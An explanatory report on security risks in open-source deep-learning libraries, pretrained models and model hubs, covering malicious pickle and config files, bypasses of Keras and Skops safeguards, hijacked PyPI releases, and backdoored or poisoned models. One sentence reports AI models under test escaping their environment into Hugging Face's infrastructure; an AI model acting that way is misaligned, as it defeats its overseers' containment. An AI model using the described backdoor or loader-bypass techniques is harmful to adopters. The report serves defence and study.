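# Security risks of open-source deep-learning libraries and pretrained models, and their missing built-in defences

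## Libraries, pretrained models and the hubs that distribute them

A deep-learning library is a collection of code for building, training and running neural networks. A pretrained model is a network already trained and published for others to use or adapt. Anyone can download thousands of both for free, and developers of AI products usually start from them. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. A maintainer is whoever publishes and updates a library or model, and an adopter is a person or firm that builds one into something of their own.

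Developers who adopt open-source libraries and pretrained models have less code to write, but they also inherit any flaws in those components. In 2016 Google's engineers realised that neural networks would let them cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) points out that those 500 lines depend on, among other things, TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library, which has 2.5 million lines of its own. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can feed it input or influence it, and its inherited attack surface is the share that comes from components its builders did not write. When 500 lines depend on 2.5 million, the inherited share is probably the larger one.

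A second worry is that a product needs protections that neither the library nor the model contains. There is disagreement over who should supply them, and at present the responsibility falls mostly to the adopter. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined how five popular frameworks and five distribution sites handle shared models. They concluded that most address the security risks partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user.

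### A door lock made of downloaded parts

Suppose a small firm wants to sell a lock that opens when it recognises a resident's face. The firm has no face dataset and no budget for training, so it downloads nearly everything. A camera above the door takes a picture. A face detector, which is a small neural network, finds the face and marks the eyes, nose and mouth, and the program uses those points to crop the face and turn it upright. An open face-recognition model then converts the cropped picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (often 512) that can be treated as a point in space. The model's publisher trained it to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

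The publisher never saw the residents, and the firm doesn't retrain anything for them. At enrolment the lock computes an embedding from each resident's photo and stores it. When somebody comes to the door, it computes a new one and compares:

unlock if maxᵢ [ f(x) · eᵢ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖eᵢ‖) ] ≥ τ

Here x is the cropped camera picture, f is the face model, and eᵢ is the stored embedding, a list of numbers, for resident i. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between f(x) and eᵢ, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The firm chooses the threshold τ. If τ is 0.4 (an invented figure, since the right one depends on the model), a resident in poor light who scores 0.55 gets in and a stranger who scores 0.1 does not. Lowering τ admits more strangers, and raising it locks out more residents.

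So the firm has written an enrolment app, code to drive the bolt, and one number. The formula also has no term for whether x shows a living person or a good photograph of one.

### From the hub to a running program

The lock uses three layers of other people's software. The bottom layer is the framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which does the arithmetic of neural networks on whatever processor is available and can save a network to a file and load it again. In a 2024 survey of Python developers that Digregorio and colleagues cite, 60% used PyTorch and 48% TensorFlow. The second layer is a task library, which provides ready-made network designs and the routines around them. Hugging Face's Transformers is one for language and many other tasks; a face-recognition library would provide detection, cropping and comparison. The third layer is the model itself, downloaded from a site called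 a model hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of five years of download records, describes Hugging Face's hub as the main global platform for models with downloadable weights since 2019.

The firm's developer begins by installing the libraries. A package manager fetches the one she asked for, along with its dependencies and their dependencies, such as numerical routines, image decoders and code for communicating with servers. She may type one name and receive several dozen packages, most of which she will never look at.

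Her program then calls a loading function with the name of a model repository, the folder in which a hub keeps one model's files. With a library like Transformers, that call sets off roughly this sequence:

1. The library contacts the hub and requests the repository's files, in their newest version unless the developer has fixed an exact one.
2. It copies to the local disk a small configuration file, which records the network's design (type, number of layers, their widths), the much larger weights file, and settings for preprocessing, such as the picture size and the scaling of pixel values.
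3. It uses the configuration to pick the matching network code from its own stock and builds an empty network.
4. It reads the weights file and fills the network with the numbers.
5. For each camera picture, it applies the preprocessing and runs the network.

If a program's preprocessing puts the colour channels in the wrong order, the network still returns an embedding, but a worse one, and no error message appears.

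At step 3, the library may have no code for the model's design. The model's repository can then supply its own Python script, and the adopter has to decide whether to run a stranger's code. Other hubs rely on such scripts. According to Digregorio and colleagues, PyTorch Hub hosts no models, and a single command fetches an entry-point script from a GitHub repository and uses it to build the model.

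Weights files also vary in format. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish self-contained formats, which hold everything needed to restore a model, from formats that hold only weights or only a configuration, so the adopter must find the network's definition elsewhere. They also distinguish formats that describe a model as plain data from formats that store program objects. Some files that store program objects can run code as soon as a program loads them.

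The adopter receives little information about where the model came from. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, crawled the whole of Hugging Face and found a model card, the page on which a publisher documents a model, in 66.4% of model repositories, but they checked only that the file existed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined the contents by generating a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of, for each reused model. The model-card part was on average 19.51% complete.

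Well-known publishers disclose little more about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the training-data description required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. For most models, "open" means that users can download the weights. The lock firm can inspect every weight in its face model without learning whose faces it was trained on or who could have altered the images.

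### Four kinds of weakness

Discussions of insecure open models often run together four problems that have different causes and need different repairs.

One is an accidental flaw in code. For example, the image decoder in the lock's software might mishandle a malformed picture file in a way that lets the file's creator run commands on the device. A visitor at the door probably can't exploit this, because the camera produces its own pictures, but someone who uploads a photo through the enrolment app can. Once the maintainer corrects the decoder, the firm and other users can remove the flaw by installing the new version.

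A malicious artefact is a file made or altered to do harm. It may run hostile code when loaded, or its weights may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Updating the library that loads the file may not help, because the library itself can be free of errors. The firm has to notice the bad file and remove it. Noticing it is hard because, as *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf and Struppek, 2023) stresses, a backdoored model appears to work as expected on clean inputs.

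A learned function can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Neural networks can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. Hintersdorf and Struppek distinguish these from backdoors by timing. An attacker inserts a backdoor by manipulating training, but uses adversarial examples only once the trained model is running. Correcting code cannot remove this weakness because it does not come from a coding error. Retraining can make a network more robust, but often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

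The last problem is a missing defence. If someone holds a resident's photo up to the lock's camera, the face model correctly recognises the resident's face, but the lock lacks presentation attack detection, a separate check for photos, screens and masks. An image generator that doesn't watermark its pictures is a similar case. Calling either omission a vulnerability of the library is hard to justify unless the maintainers promised the protection, and much of the dispute over the "gap" is about whether such omissions count as vulnerabilities.

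Lohn describes a demonstration in which researchers tampered with training data so that anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses fooled the resulting face-recognition system. A suitable pattern on the frames can also fool a network that no one has tampered with. The two attacks look alike to an onlooker but need different responses. If the model was tampered with, the firm using it should discard it and find out how it got into its systems. If it wasn't, a replacement trained in the same way may well have the same weakness, and the firm would do better to add checks around the model.

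### Who could attack the lock

The publisher is in the strongest position to do harm, because it controls every file in the repository and can change them after adopters have looked them over. Such attacks are rare but do occur. In November 2026 security researcher Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories on Hugging Face and found malware in five models advertised as "uncensored", according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*.

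A second kind of attacker tampers with an honest publisher's work before it reaches the adopter. Lohn's examples come from ordinary software, but the methods are not specific to it. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a library for securing connections between computers, and changed the code so that it sent out the secret keys. The tired developer of Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, handed the project to another volunteer, who immediately altered it to steal Bitcoin from users of one wallet program. That volunteer was both the publisher and the tamperer, so the two categories can overlap.

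A model can also be compromised before publication, when an honest publisher collects training data that somebody else has poisoned. Hintersdorf and Struppek write that manipulating less than 10% of the data is enough for many applications. The hub itself can also be attacked. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* recounts that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The article mentions no altered model files, but an intruder who could alter them would not have needed to fool any publisher.

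An outsider changes none of this and only sends inputs to the finished product, at the door or through the enrolment app. He can exploit flaws in the code, weaknesses of the learned function and missing defences, but he can use a backdoor only if he knows its trigger. If the lock uses an open face model and he can work out which one, he can download it and gain white-box access, meaning he can see its weights and structure as well as its outputs. He can then craft an adversarial example at home, with as many attempts as he likes, before trying it on the lock. Hintersdorf and Struppek note that the attacks they survey also work to some extent without white-box access, but are harder.

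### The size of the ecosystem

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public model repositories in late October 2026. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) had found 2,669,509 at the end of February, so the hub gained about half a million in eight months. Publishers created 100,576 of the repositories in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 18 million users and over 200,000 companies, according to Huang (2026). Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* also announced NVIDIA's agreement to buy the hub for $12.93 billion, but the sale had not closed by early December.

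The hub's three million repositories contain fewer than three million different models, because many hold a compressed or lightly altered copy of another model on the hub. In late October, for example, the site's list of trending models included both a popular 40-billion-parameter text model and a repackaged version of it. The figures also leave out some models an adopter might use. Lohn notes that publishers put models on GitHub and personal pages too, and that some libraries come with pretrained models built in.

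Downloads are far more concentrated than publication. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman counted 2.81 billion downloads across 3,000 leading repositories. The most downloaded had 255.4 million, about an eleventh of the total, and the least downloaded had 71,206. Friedman warns that downloads measure distribution and developer activity, not use in finished products. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds to the count each time.

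Download counts also omit the copies that adopters make and publish. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Each has its own name and publisher, and possibly its own adopters.

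## How a weakness passes from upstream code and models to the software built on them

Developers call a library or model "upstream" of the products that use it, and those products "downstream". A product inherits an upstream weakness when it contains the flawed component, or something made from it, and uses that part in a way that lets the weakness do harm. The second condition often fails. If a smart lock's face-recognition library has a faulty routine for reading video files and the lock never reads video, the product contains the flaw but isn't exposed to it, at least until someone adds a video feature.

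A fix spreads less easily than the flaw it corrects. A maintainer may correct the video routine in an afternoon, but the residents benefit only after the firm has installed the corrected version, rebuilt its own software and sent the update to locks already on people's doors. How much of that happens automatically depends on how the flaw got into the product.

### Package dependencies

Installing a library also installs the packages it depends on, along with any flaws in them. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers, compared with 14 for requests, a popular Python package for communicating with websites. The counts seem to include packages that only a library's own developers need, so an ordinary installation probably includes fewer.

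Python does not isolate these packages from one another. They share the running program's memory, and any of them can change the others' variables. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this harmlessly with a dependency that sets PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0, so a program that imports both gets 3.0 whenever it looks up pi. A hijacked progress-bar package in the lock could lower the threshold τ in much the same way. The lock would then start admitting strangers without producing any unusual network traffic for a security tool to detect.

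A package manager can deliver an upstream fix to the adopter automatically, because it looks up available versions at each fresh installation. It will bring in a corrected release if the developer required "version 1.0 or later", but not if they required "exactly 1.80.0". A lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package, also holds back fixes until the developer regenerates it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that language-model repositories frequently depend on packages with known vulnerabilities. This suggests that developers are slow to adopt patched versions, though some of those vulnerabilities may have had no patch.

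Developers can also finish a fix but leave it out of the version people are using. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services in one format. Its developers fixed runaway memory use in the code for their next version on September 3, 2026, but two days later they declared version 1.100.0 stable without the fix. According to an incident report from LiteLLM (2026), one customer's servers crashed repeatedly between September 7 and 9, before the developers released the fix in version 1.100.1. This was a reliability fault, but a security patch could be left out in the same way.

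### Memory errors in library code

Python is too slow for the arithmetic of a neural network, so frameworks do it in operators, compiled routines that each perform one step, such as multiplying two matrices or resizing a picture. Programmers write most operators in C++ or in languages for graphics processors, which allow direct access to memory. Suppose an operator looks up entries in a table of 1,000 rows and an input specifies row 5,000. If the operator doesn't check that the row exists, it reads memory beyond the table. The program may crash, return nonsense or reveal other data in its memory. If the operator writes to that location instead of reading from it, a skilled attacker can sometimes take control of the program.

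File parsers, which decode pictures, sound and stored models, are prone to the same error because they work with sizes that the file's creator chose. Many Python packages also bundle their own compiled copy of a decoder, so if the lock firm updates the operating system's copy, the bundled one does not change.

Researchers have known about such flaws since at least 2018, when Xiao and colleagues characterised security risks in deep-learning implementations. Nguyen and colleagues still cite that work for vulnerabilities in individual operators. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites later work by Filus and Domańska describing several vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and how hard they are to detect.

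### Copied source code

Programmers also copy single files from one another's projects, which package managers don't track. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one flaw through several inference servers, which are programs that run a model and answer requests. These servers often spread the work over several processes or machines, which exchange messages through the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version has a convenient function for deserialization, which turns stored or transmitted data back into objects in memory. The function uses pickle, Python's own storage format, and loading pickle data can call other functions.

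In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on messages from the network without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection could run commands on the machine. The researchers then found nearly identical code in five other servers. In SGLang, the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both SGLang and vLLM. Oligo reports no such sign of copying for Meta's and NVIDIA's servers, so their programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

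| Server | Response to the flaw |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-data format |
| vLLM | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another plain-data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
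| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve (a research project) | No fix |

Meta's correction did not fix the other five. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their versions seven months later, but vLLM's older engine stayed vulnerable, according to CybersecAsia. A tool that checks package names and versions against a list of known flaws is little help here, because a copied file has no package name or version of its own.

Adopters also get conflicting information about how urgent the problem is. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A firm that rushes to fix only critical flaws, those scored 9 or above, would act immediately only if it used the higher score. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Oligo did not say how many ran the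 flawed code, and it sells a product that detects this kind of attack.

### Permissive default settings

Programs keep a library's default settings unless their developers change them, so a maintainer's preference for convenience ends up in software whose authors never thought about it. In one mild example, Hugging Face's Datasets library skips checksum comparisons by default to save time, though they would reveal whether anyone had altered the downloaded files.

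When a maintainer makes a default safer, the change reaches only adopters who update and have not set the option themselves. Code that explicitly sets the permissive option, perhaps to get rid of an error message, keeps it through every update. Old model files can also bypass a safer default. Keras, a library for building neural networks, added a "safe mode" to guard against model files that carry code. But Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still handles files from version 2.12 or earlier in the old way, so a fully updated installation can remain vulnerable.

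### Hijacked releases

Automatic updates can deliver malware as quickly as they deliver fixes. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. The malware collected cloud credentials, access keys and other secrets. In one version, it ran as soon as someone installed the package, before any program had used it.

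Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports an exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, based on PyPI's public download logs, reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. Automated builds inflate download counts here too, so neither figure is a count of victims.

The two accounts agree better on how adopters behaved. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI calculated that 40–50% of those installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The same calculation with FutureSearch's figures gives about 60%. FutureSearch also found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency, or 88%, had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. A lock file would have protected the developers of those packages in their own builds, but not anyone installing the packages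 afresh, because the installer uses the published version range and not the developer's lock file.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process, but on October 21 the same process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the hackers used stolen GitHub tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages. LiteLLM's developers believe that a token came from the logs of one of their servers, which was open to the internet, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. FutureSearch had argued that the March attack would have failed if PyPI had accepted LiteLLM uploads only from a designated build process. That is plausible, but the October malware came from the designated process and had a genuine signature.

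Besides LiteLLM, attackers also targeted Lightning, a package for training PyTorch models that averages 311,000 downloads a day, and uploaded two malicious versions of it on April 30. Hopper (2026), in *Lightning Got Owned*, notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where the latest release was from January. In OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the maintainers advised users to go back to version 2.6.1, replace every credential that might have leaked and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. Credentials need replacing because stolen ones keep working even after a user installs a safe version. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, describes a similar attack in November, when hackers published two versions containing login-stealing malware in about half an hour.

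An attacker doesn't always need the maintainer's credentials. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name torchtriton. PyTorch's daily test builds relied on a genuine package of that name from PyTorch's own index, but Python's installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI.

PyPI suggests configuring the installer to ignore versions less than, for example, three days old. This would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, each of which lasted under three hours on PyPI. It would also delay urgent patches, so it needs an exception for security updates, which some update tools make by default. Another drawback is that people who install new versions early help detect malware. In March, 13 users reported the malware to PyPI, and FutureSearch thinks people noticed it because a bug made it launch copies of itself endlessly. If most developers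 waited three days, detection would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads, and they could miss less conspicuous malware.

### Container images

A container image packs a program with its libraries, system files and sometimes its models, so that the program runs the same way on any machine. The image keeps the versions it was built with. If the lock firm builds an image in March and a maintainer fixes a flaw in one of its libraries in April, the image still has the flaw until somebody rebuilds it with the fixed version, and each lock has the flaw until somebody installs the new image on it.

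Older versions are sometimes safer. The March attack did not affect the official LiteLLM image because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The October attack did affect it, and anyone who ran the image tagged "latest" or "main-stable" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC on October 21 may have run the malicious version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. A tag is a label that publishers can move from one image to another, so adopters who want an image that can't change have to specify it by its checksum.

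### Fine-tuned models and other uses of flagged ones

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, producing a new set of weights under a new name, often in the same file format as the original. If the original's publisher later replaces a risky file, models already fine-tuned from the original do not change.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how far risky models spread through fine-tuning, code and packages. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its scan database by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, looked for the names in the code of Spaces, which are web apps hosted by Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's metadata to find which models were fine-tuned from which.

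The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) on GitHub, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Of those repositories, 111 produced a total of 185 software packages, mostly container images. The flagged models had 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 43 of which were also flagged. The researchers also found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces.

Fine-tuning seems to spread weaknesses to a fairly limited extent. Only 136 flagged models had any recorded derivatives, and four of those models account for about half of the 419 derivatives. The derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, an average of about 55 each. But some derivatives are surely missing, because the metadata depends on publishers naming the model they started from.

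The main case in the study is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a model that classifies text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues report that its name appears 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories and also in 82 Spaces, and that five repositories publish production container images containing it. Developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it. Four of these have moved to safetensors, a format that stores only data, while the other 20 kept the pickle format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, but several triggered warnings.

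One project named in the study is Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The model's name appears there in a TypeScript file, and TypeScript doesn't load Python pickles by itself. Activepieces probably calls a remote service to run the model, in which case the risky file never reaches its users' computers.

A flag means that a scanner detected something in the file that could run code or otherwise misbehave, which is weak evidence of what the publisher intended. The most referenced model in the study, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test file from Hugging Face, which developers use mainly in automated checks of their software. The model with the most derivatives is YOLO11, an object detector from the software maker Ultralytics. Nguyen and colleagues write at one point of "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they also say that their counts do not imply actual exploitation.

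After excluding test files and everything not written in Python, the researchers had 1,156 files in 817 repositories, about a sixth of the repositories they began with. This smaller set is better evidence of real use. In it they found 553 places where code loads a flagged model in a way that would let the reported flaw work. Of these, 533 involved deserialization. In 272 of them the code called functions that offer no safeguard, and in the other 261 it switched off an available safeguard or didn't mention it. Not mentioning a safeguard is dangerous only if the installed version of the library leaves it off by default, and the source code alone often doesn't reveal which version that is. The researchers also didn't run any of the programs, so some of the 553 places may never execute. But a search for exact names misses private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

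They report no sign of developers checking where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. They turned each of the 1,156 files into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the program, extracted the part connected to the model's name, and used an algorithm to find the most frequent patterns for each framework. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns. In most, the name goes straight into a loading function or passes through a variable or helper function first. In others, an "if" statement comes first, but it only chooses which model to load or checks whether a copy is already on the disk.

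This method finds only practices that many developers share. If three of the 817 projects compared checksums, each in its own way, the method would probably miss them. It would probably also miss a check in a separate deployment script that never mentions the model's name. The result supports the claim that such checks are not common in open-source Python code, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that validation may not be entirely absent.

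Developers would have to make an extra effort to run such checks. For ordinary packages, tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with lists of known flaws and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no equally mature tool for models. Protect AI's warning about distilbert-student appears on the model's page at the hub, but a developer who typed the model's name into a program two years ago has little reason to revisit that page.

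## Model files that can run code when they are loaded

Protect AI's warning about distilbert-student concerned its pickle file. PyTorch's developers originally chose pickle for saving networks, and many models still come as pickle files. A pickle file stores a small program for rebuilding objects, rather than the objects themselves, so anyone who loads one runs a program that somebody else wrote.

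### How loading a pickle calls functions

When a Python program saves a date with pickle, the date's raw bytes in memory would mean nothing to another program, so pickle stores instructions for recreating it: find the class `date` in the module `datetime` and call it with 2026, 12 and 5. The programmer of any class can choose which function and arguments pickle stores. This makes pickle convenient because it can save kinds of objects its designers didn't anticipate, including newly defined neural networks.

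When another program loads the file, Python does roughly the following:

1. It reads the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which the newest item comes off first.
2. For some instructions, it puts a plain value on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text.
3. For an instruction that contains the name of a module and of something inside it, Python imports the module and puts the function or class with that name on the stack.
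4. For a "call" instruction, it takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.
5. When the instructions end, it gives the program the object that remains.

In plain pickle, steps 3 and 4 work for any function that Python can import, including functions that run operating-system commands. If an attacker writes a file that names one of these functions, Python calls it at step 4, before the program has any object to inspect. The same file can then build a good face model, so the lock firm's developer would see a lock that works.

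An attacker's command in a model file runs with the permissions of the program that loads the file. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in how NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec library loads checkpoints, which are saved states of a model. The flaw could let an attacker run commands with root privileges, which give full control of the machine.

PyTorch's own files need very little of what pickle can do. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved file is a ZIP archive that stores the weights as raw numbers in one folder and everything else in a pickle called data.pkl. For the face model, that pickle would hold the names and shapes of the layers, plus calls to the functions that turn the raw numbers back into tensors, the arrays that a network computes with. Loading it would require only a handful of approved functions.

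Thoemmes (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*, reports a consensus that nobody can be completely certain that a pickle file is safe by inspecting it without running it. R, Julia and Java have storage formats with a similar weakness.

### Code or data, whole models or weights alone

Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based formats, such as pickle, which store program objects, from data-based formats, which only describe the model, for example in JSON. The table combines this distinction with another they make, between self-contained files and files that contain only weights.

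| Format and setting | Representation | What it restores | What limits the code that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | Code (pickle) | Whole model, in many cases | Nothing |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | Code (pickle) | Weights | A list of approved functions |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | Data (JSON) | Whole model | A ban on stored Python code, and checks on imports |
| Keras, safe_mode=False | Data and code | Whole model | Nothing |
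| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data | Whole model | TensorFlow's operations, some of which can reach files |
| ONNX | Data | Whole model | A fixed set of operators, which add-ons can extend |
| Skops | Data (JSON) | Whole model | The user's approval of unfamiliar types |
| safetensors | Data | Weights | No place for program objects |
| GGUF | Data | Weights, settings and a chat template | Network code that comes from the program running the model |

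Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF for future work, but both fit the scheme. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a safetensors file can hold only weights and one JSON object of metadata. GGUF is a format for running language models on local machines. Its chat template is a small script that the local program applies to every prompt. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how attackers used that script in November's malicious "uncensored" models.

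A weights-only file doesn't include the code that defines the network, so that code must come from somewhere else, and the risk depends on the source. If the lock firm takes the definition from an established face-recognition library and the weights from a stranger's safetensors file, the stranger has supplied only numbers. But if the firm also copies the definition from the stranger's repository, it is running the stranger's code.

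Published ratings of the formats conflict. Thoemmes lists SavedModel as free of code that runs during deserialization, while Digregorio and colleagues write that it allows arbitrary code execution by design. Both can be right. A SavedModel contains a graph of TensorFlow operations, and Zhu and colleagues, whom Digregorio and colleagues cite, abused TensorFlow's functions to access files and the network while a model was running. Loading such a file may do no harm, but users are still at risk because they download models to run them.

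The developers of scikit-learn, a library of mostly older machine-learning methods, call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models. Thoemmes judges it more harshly because a model can contain custom layers with their own code. The risk probably depends on whether the adopter installs the extensions that a particular model requires.

### Six flaws in formats that avoid pickle

Loading a model can run arbitrary code even when the model is saved in a data format. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown ways to do this by reading the source code of Keras and Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for saving scikit-learn models. Both libraries store a whole model as a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside, and their developers present this as a secure way to share models.

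Keras's safe mode addresses one known danger, the Lambda layer, which lets a model's author put any Python function into a network. Keras stores the function as compiled code and refuses to load it when safe_mode=True, the default.

Keras model files could also run code without a Lambda layer. The JSON description names a module and a class for each layer, and Keras imported whatever it named. If that was an ordinary function, Keras made no further checks. A file could therefore present Python's function for running commands as a layer, and the command as that layer's input. This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Keras 3.9 fixed it by restricting imports to an allowlist of a few trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

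But Keras's own modules contain powerful functions too. Digregorio and colleagues built a model that called one of them to turn off safe mode during loading, after which Keras would accept stored code. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog independently reported an overlapping flaw. Keras's developers then required every imported object to belong to a class that Keras can save, and blocked several internal functions by name.

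The remaining Keras flaw was easy to exploit. Keras still loads an older format, HDF5. When a developer turned on safe mode to load an HDF5 file, Keras ignored the setting without warning and ran any malicious code in the model's Lambda layers.

Skops lists any unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only after the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues found that this list could be wrong. Skops left one field unchecked, so a file could use that field to reach dangerous built-in Python functions while the user was asked to approve only a harmless type, such as an integer. Skops also checked a two-part name but used only the second part, so an attacker could make the name look safe by changing the first. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

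The sixth flaw was in the Skops tool for writing model cards. If the model file wasn't a ZIP archive, the tool silently switched to joblib, a loader that uses pickle. It ignored the file's extension, so a pickle with a Skops extension would still run. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to explicitly permit this switch.

Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw to Google's Open Source Security Team, which coordinates reports for Google-affiliated projects. The team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and explained that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any longer. A security boundary is a protection that a vendor commits to maintaining, so any way to bypass it counts as a vulnerability. The team thought a truly safe mode wasn't possible in Python for this purpose, and conceded that safe_mode may have been a poor name.

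The team also made clear that it didn't speak for Keras's developers. In version 3.11.3, the developers fixed the flaw by applying safe mode, including its newer restrictions, to HDF5 files as well. For anyone on that version, this closes the gap that Smith and Ingram described in the handling of old files. One can agree with both groups, because maintainers can fix a particular flaw without being able to promise that there are no others.

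The six flaws show that a model file is not safe just because it is JSON. Keras and Skops are still less dangerous than plain pickle, because each flaw was a fixable error, whereas pickle calls functions by design. Formats differ mostly in how much choice a file's author has over the code that runs. In the unpatched versions of Keras, the author could name almost any function. In ONNX, the author picks from a list of mathematical operators, and in safetensors, the author supplies only numbers and a little text. Digregorio and colleagues similarly argue that the more a format can represent, the larger its attack surface.

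More flaws may well turn up, because few people seem to have looked for them. The catalogue had no entries for the .keras format or safe mode and only one for Skops. A lack of entries doesn't show that a format is safe, because developers can fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Keras's developers did this in January 2025 when they fixed an insecure way of loading weights, even though someone had reported it to a bug-bounty platform in February 2024, apparently without success.

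Many users may also stay on old versions. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but the next two were both from 2023, version 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and version 2.13.1 with 900,000. Digregorio and colleagues treat this only as a hint that users are slow to upgrade.

### Instructions in a model's metadata

The safetensors format cannot store functions, but the software around it can reintroduce them. In April 2025, Unit 42 notified NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple of flaws in three open-source libraries. NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building AI models, Salesforce's Uni2TS supports forecasting models, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, encodes images for other models to process.

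All three libraries use Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. A Hydra configuration might name a layer class and give the layer's width, and Hydra then calls the class with that width. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any function. Someone who altered the configuration in a model's files could name a function that executes Python code, and the library would call that function while loading the model. This works like steps 3 and 4 of loading a pickle, except that the instructions are in a text file.

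Uni2TS accepts weights only as safetensors, so the weights file was harmless, but the config.json next to it could run commands. FlexTok could read its configuration from metadata inside the safetensors file itself. NeMo packs the configuration and weights into one archive. Its flaw had existed since at least 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format.

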